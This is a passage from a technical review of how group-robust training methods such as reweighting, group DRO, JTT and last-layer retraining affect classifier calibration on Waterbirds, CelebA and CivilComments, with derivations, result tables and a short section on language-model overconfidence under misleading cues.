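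Lighter forms of adaptation can also worsen calibration. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) measured ECE on classes that were absent from the tuning data. The original model averaged 4.4% over 11 datasets. CoOp, which replaces the words of the description with learned vectors, raised the average to 13.8% and raised ECE on a dataset of aircraft types from 6.6% to 28.4%. Other methods stayed close to the original model's average, and one, PromptSRC, lowered it to 3.8%. The choice of adaptation method can therefore affect a model's calibration more than its pretraining did.

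None of these results separates the groups, so they leave CLIP's worst-group calibration unknown.

### Large language models

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) compared language models' confidence with their accuracy when a cue is misleading. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as in MultiNLI. In some test sets, the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The judge thanked the clerk" is paired with "The clerk thanked the judge". The models tended to answer that such sentences do follow.

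The models' confidence rarely fell below 60% and often exceeded their accuracy by a wide margin. This margin was notably larger on the test sets with shortcuts than on the standard one. The paper concludes that the models have heightened confidence in the spurious patterns, but the gap between confidence and accuracy can grow without any rise in confidence. If a model is 75% confident on both sets and its accuracy falls from 65% to 45%, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. The result does show that confidence did not fall as far as accuracy when the cue was wrong, which is what harms users.

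The models tested include GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. Current models are much more capable, and many of these sentence pairs are probably easy for them. However, the HateCheck results showed that misleading words can still cause errors in recent models.

More recent work on confidence does not isolate spurious cues. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested commercial models on tasks of varying difficulty. The models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy across tasks. A minority group is a hard task for a model that relies on the misleading cue, so if the same pattern holds, the model would be overconfident on that group and show less overconfidence, or even underconfidence, on the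 majority.

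## Whether robust training closes the gap

Robust training methods give more weight to examples that have little influence in standard training. On the three benchmarks, the best of them raise worst-group accuracy by 10 to 28 points. But reweighting examples also changes which probabilities minimise the loss. At best, the resulting classifier is calibrated for a population whose group proportions differ from those of the data it is usually used on.

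### How weights change the best probabilities

Suppose that a fraction r of the examples that look like x have label 1. If examples with label 1 have weight w₁ and the others have weight w₀, then predicting a probability p at x costs, on average,

$$-\,w_1\, r \log p \;-\; w_0\,(1-r)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

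The best odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the weights. Standard training weights all examples equally, so the best p is r. Reweighting usually weights each example by the inverse of the size of its label-and-attribute group.

In the CelebA training set, each blond man then gets 48.2 times the weight of a non-blond man. If 10% of photographs of men with darkish hair are tagged "blond", the weighting raises the odds of that tag from their true value of 1/9 to 5.36, which is a probability of 84%. For women the weight ratio is only 3.13, so the same 10% becomes 26%.

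The classifier labels these photographs "blond" with 84% confidence. That confidence would be correct if blond men were as common as non-blond men. In the natural population, the label is right 10% of the time, so the classifier is overconfident by 74 points.

Reweighting changes the best prediction much less for clear photographs. A true probability of 0.01% becomes 0.5%, and the prediction does not change at all if the photograph fully determines the label. The gender-only predictor changes the most, to 50% for both men and women. Gender does not predict hair color in the reweighted population, so a network has to use the hair to reduce its loss.

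Temperature scaling cannot undo the effect of reweighting, which adds ln 48.2 = 3.9 to the "blond" logit for men and 1.1 for women. A temperature only multiplies logits by a positive number, so it can never bring a predicted probability of 84% below 50%. Platt scaling can also subtract a constant, but it subtracts the same one for both genders.

Whether the change helps or hurts depends on the test set. The next table shows a classifier's odds of "waterbird" or "blond" divided by the correct odds for the test set, so 1 is ideal. It assumes the classifier has learned the best probabilities for its (weighted) training set.

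| Test photographs | Standard training | Inverse group weights |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, land background | 0.056 | 3.5 |
| Waterbirds, water background | 20 | 3.5 |
| CelebA, men | 0.87 | 42 |
| CelebA, women | 1.26 | 3.9 |

Reweighting should therefore improve average calibration on the balanced Waterbirds test set and worsen it on CelebA, at least where photographs are ambiguous.

### Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

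Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, adjusts the group weights during training. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a small step size times that group's loss, then updates the network on the weighted loss. If all groups end with equal weight, the result is the same as above. If blond men end with twice the weight of non-blond men, the ratio doubles to 96.4 and the 10% photographs get 91%. In convex problems, a group whose loss stays below the maximum ends with zero weight. The population for which the classifier is calibrated therefore depends on which groups are hardest and is not chosen in advance.

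Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for training. As Yang and colleagues describe it, JTT trains one network normally, then trains a second network with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. The weight depends on the first network's prediction as well as the label, which has an odd effect on ambiguous examples.

Suppose the first network's errors are given 10 times the weight, the default in their benchmark, and that network has not memorised its training labels. Where 10% of photographs are blond, the first network predicts "not blond", so its errors are the blond ones, and the second network's best prediction is a 53% chance of blond. Where 60% are blond, the errors are the non-blond ones, and the second network's best prediction is a 13% chance of blond. An ideal second network would reverse the first network's prediction wherever the predicted label has a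 true probability below 91%. Real networks are too smooth to match these ideal predictions exactly, but the ideal predictions themselves are not calibrated for any fixed mixture of the groups.

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features of a normally trained network and refits only the final linear layer on held-out data with balanced groups. It again targets the population with equal groups. The balanced set can be very small. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists validation sets with 133 waterbirds on land and 182 blond men, so balancing the four groups in each set leaves 532 and 728 photographs. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs and can usually separate so few photographs without error. The classifier's confidence then depends largely on the strength of the regularisation.

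### Worst-group accuracy and ECE across 19 algorithms

These predictions can be tested against results from Yang and colleagues, whose appendix lists worst-group accuracy and overall ECE for 19 algorithms, averaged over three runs. The figures below are from the setting where group labels are available for both training and model selection.

| Method | Waterbirds accuracy | Waterbirds ECE | CelebA accuracy | CelebA ECE | CivilComments accuracy | CivilComments ECE |
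|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 12.9% | 62.6% | 3.3% | 63.7% | 8.1% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 7.0% | 89.7% | 7.9% | 72.5% | 12.0% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 9.1% | 89.0% | 8.0% | 70.6% | 12.2% |
| JTT | 72.0% | 9.0% | 70.0% | 4.1% | 64.3% | 10.2% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 7.1% | 90.4% | 8.9% | 69.6% | 16.6% |

(Accuracy is for the worst group, ECE for the whole test set.)

All four robust methods lower ECE on Waterbirds and raise it on CelebA and CivilComments. Across the 19 algorithms, the rank correlation between worst-group accuracy and ECE is −0.63 on Waterbirds, +0.44 on CelebA and +0.19 on CivilComments. LDAM, LfF and CVaR DRO each have an ECE between 21% and 33% on at least one dataset, and without them the correlations are −0.50, +0.87 and +0.71.

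Lower ECE is better, so a negative correlation between ECE and worst-group accuracy would mean that calibration and accuracy improve together. Yang and colleagues report a clear negative correlation but call it a fundamental trade-off. Their tables do show a trade-off on CelebA and CivilComments, where the correlation is positive.

Accuracy alone explains part of the pattern, since a very confident classifier has an ECE close to its error rate. DFR raises average accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.1% to 92.3% and lowers it on CelebA from 95.1% to 91.9%. But on CelebA, DFR's ECE of 8.9% exceeds its error rate of 8.1%, so at least 0.8 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence.

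On CelebA, the largest overconfidence on any group very likely shrank with DFR, while the average ECE nearly tripled. With DFR, no group can be overconfident by more than 9.6 points. Standard training was more overconfident than that on its worst group unless its mean confidence there was below 72.2%, which is unlikely. This conclusion is inferred from accuracy, and it doesn't show how underconfident DFR is on the other groups.

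Overall ECE is also a poor criterion for choosing a model. Yang and colleagues compared 14 criteria for deciding when to stop training without group labels. Compared with the best possible stopping point, stopping at the lowest ECE lowered worst-group accuracy by 11.0 points on Waterbirds, 20.5 on CelebA and 14.4 on CivilComments. Lowest ECE was the worst criterion on average over the 12 datasets. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worse class lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.8, 5.0 and 3.2 points on the same three datasets.

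Newer work on robust training does not necessarily report calibration. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) both list worst-group and average accuracy as their metrics.

### Calibration by identity after robust training

Surana is an exception and measured ECE by identity on CivilComments for three versions of DistilBERT. One used standard training, one used inverse group weights capped at 50, and one used group DRO. Adding each reported gap to the ECE of the background comments, which mention no identity, gives these values:

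| Comments mentioning | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| White | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Black | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| Jewish | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Muslim | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Male | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Female | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Christian | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.110 |

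Reweighting widened the gap to the background for every identity, up to 0.232 for comments mentioning white people. Sampling noise cannot explain the gap for that group, because a calibrated classifier with similar accuracy would have an ECE of at most about 0.08 on 276 comments.

The changed odds are probably not the main cause either. They would raise the toxicity scores of ambiguous comments, but the mean score of harmless comments mentioning white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129, while the share of them scoring above 0.99 rose from zero to 3.8%. Scores moved towards both extremes, as expected if the network had memorised small, heavily weighted groups. If the background error rate was still about 5%, the error rate on comments mentioning white people was about 27%. That is close to the ECE of 0.257, as it would be if the network were almost certain of every answer.

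Group DRO left no significant calibration gap between any identity and the background, mainly because calibration on the background got worse. The largest ECE on any group was 0.145, almost the same as the 0.144 under standard training. The intervals for the gaps are also wide. For comments mentioning Jewish people, the interval runs from −0.024 to +0.122, so a sizeable gap could remain.

The overall ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.042 with reweighting and to 0.134 with group DRO, but the last two totals are too high to fit the values in the table. Background comments make up 91% of the test set, so under group DRO they can contribute at most 0.107. For the total to reach 0.134, the identity comments together would need an ECE of about 0.30, but no listed group exceeds 0.145. Overlap between the groups is unlikely to explain such a difference. For reweighting, the identity comments would need an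 ECE of 0.21, while the listed groups average 0.13. Different bins or a mistake in one of the calculations could explain the mismatch.

Surana also reports no repeated training runs. The bootstrap intervals measure uncertainty from the choice of test comments, and the only stated random seed is for splitting the data. A second run of group DRO might give quite different results.

The group DRO model's fitted temperature of 1.0 also needs an explanation. If every prediction had 99% confidence and the model were overconfident by 13.4 points, the best temperature would be about 2.6. If accuracy were 95% and the model were underconfident by 13.4 points, the best temperature would be about 0.5. The temperature search covered both values.

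A temperature of 1.0 could still be right if errors of opposite sign cancel. The fitting condition multiplies each error by its margin, so one wrong answer at 99.5% confidence balances about 25 answers with 80% confidence and 95% accuracy. This is possible because the model did produce some very confident false alarms. But the coarse grid suggested earlier, or a fault in the code, would also explain the value of 1.0. Reporting the validation loss at several temperatures would show whether 1.0 is right.

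### Abstention after group DRO

In Surana's experiment, the error rate of the classifier trained with group DRO rose as it abstained on its least confident predictions. Surana attributes this to the high ECE, but abstention depends on how the predictions rank by confidence, not on how high the confidences are.

A shift in the odds could change that order, unlike a change of temperature. About 8% of the comments are toxic, so giving both labels equal weight multiplies the odds of toxicity by 11.5. A harmless comment with a toxicity score of 5% then moves to 38%, so confidence in this correct prediction falls from 95% to 62%. For a harmless comment wrongly flagged as toxic with a score of 60%, confidence rises to 95%. A confidence threshold between the two predictions would have rejected the false alarm before the shift but rejects the correct prediction after it.

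Some of the results fit this explanation. Group DRO raised the scores of 68% to 76% of the harmless comments examined. Surana also reports that background comments kept 83% of the group weight, but doesn't say how much of it went to toxic ones. That share would determine the shift.

Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that after group DRO, abstention raised worst-group accuracy on all five of their datasets, including CelebA, where abstention had lowered it after standard training. Worst-group accuracy improved about as fast as under the group-agnostic reference, though it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The worst group's margins also became much more similar to the other groups', although group DRO does not directly aim for this.

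They did not measure ECE, so their models may have been poorly calibrated too. Yang and colleagues' results partly support Surana on calibration, since group DRO raised ECE on CivilComments from 8.1% to 12.2% over three runs. The results of the two abstention experiments conflict only on the order of the confidences, and several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced group DRO for neural networks, found that it needs extra regularisation, either a stronger penalty on large weights than usual or early stopping, because a network that fits all its training data has almost no loss left in any group. Surana trained for two passes through the training data and describes no extra regularisation.

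The groups also differ between studies. Jones and colleagues used four groups on CivilComments, the smallest with 2,446 training comments. Surana formed groups by combining many identities with the two labels, and four of the eight reported identities have fewer than 50 toxic test comments. Validation data are equally scarce, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that tuning is unreliable when the validation set has few minority examples.

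Group DRO's performance depends considerably on tuning. Surana reduced the step size for the group weights from 0.01 to 0.001 after problems with the larger value. On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy is 78.6% in Yang and colleagues' benchmark but 91.4% in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025). One run with one configuration is therefore weak evidence that group DRO and abstention are incompatible in general.

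### Training for calibration in several environments

Wald and colleagues add a calibration penalty, called CLOvE, to the training loss, whereas the methods above affect confidence as a side effect. The penalty is computed separately for each environment, such as each hospital. For every pair of examples in an environment, correctness minus confidence is calculated for each example, and the two values are multiplied. The product is then weighted by how similar the two confidences are. If the classifier is overconfident on many examples with similar confidence, many of these products are large and positive, which raises the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the classifier is calibrated in every training environment.

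Their theorem states when such a classifier must ignore spurious features. Besides the linear classifier, Gaussian features and number of environments mentioned earlier, it requires that

- the label is equally common in every environment,
- the core features have the same distribution given the label everywhere, while the means and covariances of the spurious features vary, and
- the environments differ in a sufficiently general way.

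The last condition fails only for exceptional combinations of environments. If all the conditions hold, a classifier that is calibrated in every training environment must put zero weight on the spurious features, and it is then calibrated in every other environment of this kind. The proof assumes unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues treat it more as motivation for their method than as a full justification.

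The conditions are hard to meet on these benchmarks. They require more than two environments per spurious feature, so eight environments would cover at most three features. The environments must also differ in how strongly the attribute is correlated with the label, as two hospitals might. Calibration across attribute groups does not rule out reliance on the attribute. For example, the gender-only predictor uses nothing except gender, yet it is perfectly calibrated on both men and women.

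Wald and colleagues tested CLOvE on WILDS datasets, including FMoW (satellite images labeled by land use) and Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals), by fine-tuning the top layers of trained networks. They compared it with isotonic regression on the pooled data and with a robust version of isotonic regression that minimizes squared error in the worst environment.

| Dataset and original training | Original accuracy | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
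|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, standard | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17, standard | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments, standard | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| CivilComments, group DRO | 71.7% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 80.1% |

FMoW accuracy is measured on the worst-performing region, and Camelyon17 accuracy is measured on an unseen hospital. The CivilComments measure is labeled average group accuracy in the caption but described as worst-case performance in the text.

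On FMoW, nearly all of the gain comes from treating the environments separately. On CivilComments, pooled isotonic regression provides 13.3 of the 16.7 points gained after standard training. It uses only the score, not the identity, so most of the gain must come from moving the score at which a comment counts as toxic. The table reports only accuracies, so it does not show whether CLOvE reduces the calibration error of the worst identity group.

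Calibration measured separately in each environment may be more useful for choosing a model than pooled ECE. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color is correlated with the label in training, with the correlation reversed in the test set. The average ECE over the training environments had a −0.92 correlation with test accuracy. They recommend choosing the model with the lowest average ECE only from among those that are accurate enough.

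### Lowering confidence on known errors

Data-driven confidence minimisation, the method of Choi and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained network with two losses. The first is the usual loss, on training examples and on validation examples that the network classified correctly. The second, with half the weight, trains the network to give all labels equal probability on a separate "uncertainty" set. When the task is to detect unfamiliar kinds of input, this set is unlabeled data. For Waterbirds, it is the validation photographs that the network misclassified, so the method needs class labels for validation photographs but no group labels.

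With two labels, photographs that resemble only the uncertainty set should end up with 50% confidence. For a kind of photograph that is equally common in both sets, the best confidence is at most (1 + 0.25)/1.5, or 83%.

| Waterbirds | ECE at training proportions | ECE on balanced test set | Accuracy on balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 3.4% | 15.1% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning without the second loss | 1.1% | 15.3% | 85.9% |
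| Confidence minimisation | 1.8% | 13.9% | 86.5% |

The test ECE fell by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.7, while the error rate fell by 2.2 points, so better accuracy could account for the whole drop in ECE. The effect may be weak partly because few errors were known. At an error rate of 3.2%, the 2,397 validation photographs yield about 77 errors, and fewer than half of these belong to a minority group, based on the earlier estimate of group accuracies.

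The method did much better on Camelyon17, where it lowered ECE on unseen hospitals from 28.2% to 11.5% and raised accuracy from 63.1% to 78.7%. Choi and colleagues argue that the uncertainty set must contain examples like those the network will get wrong in use. A validation set with the same group proportions as the training set contains few such examples when the minority group is rare.
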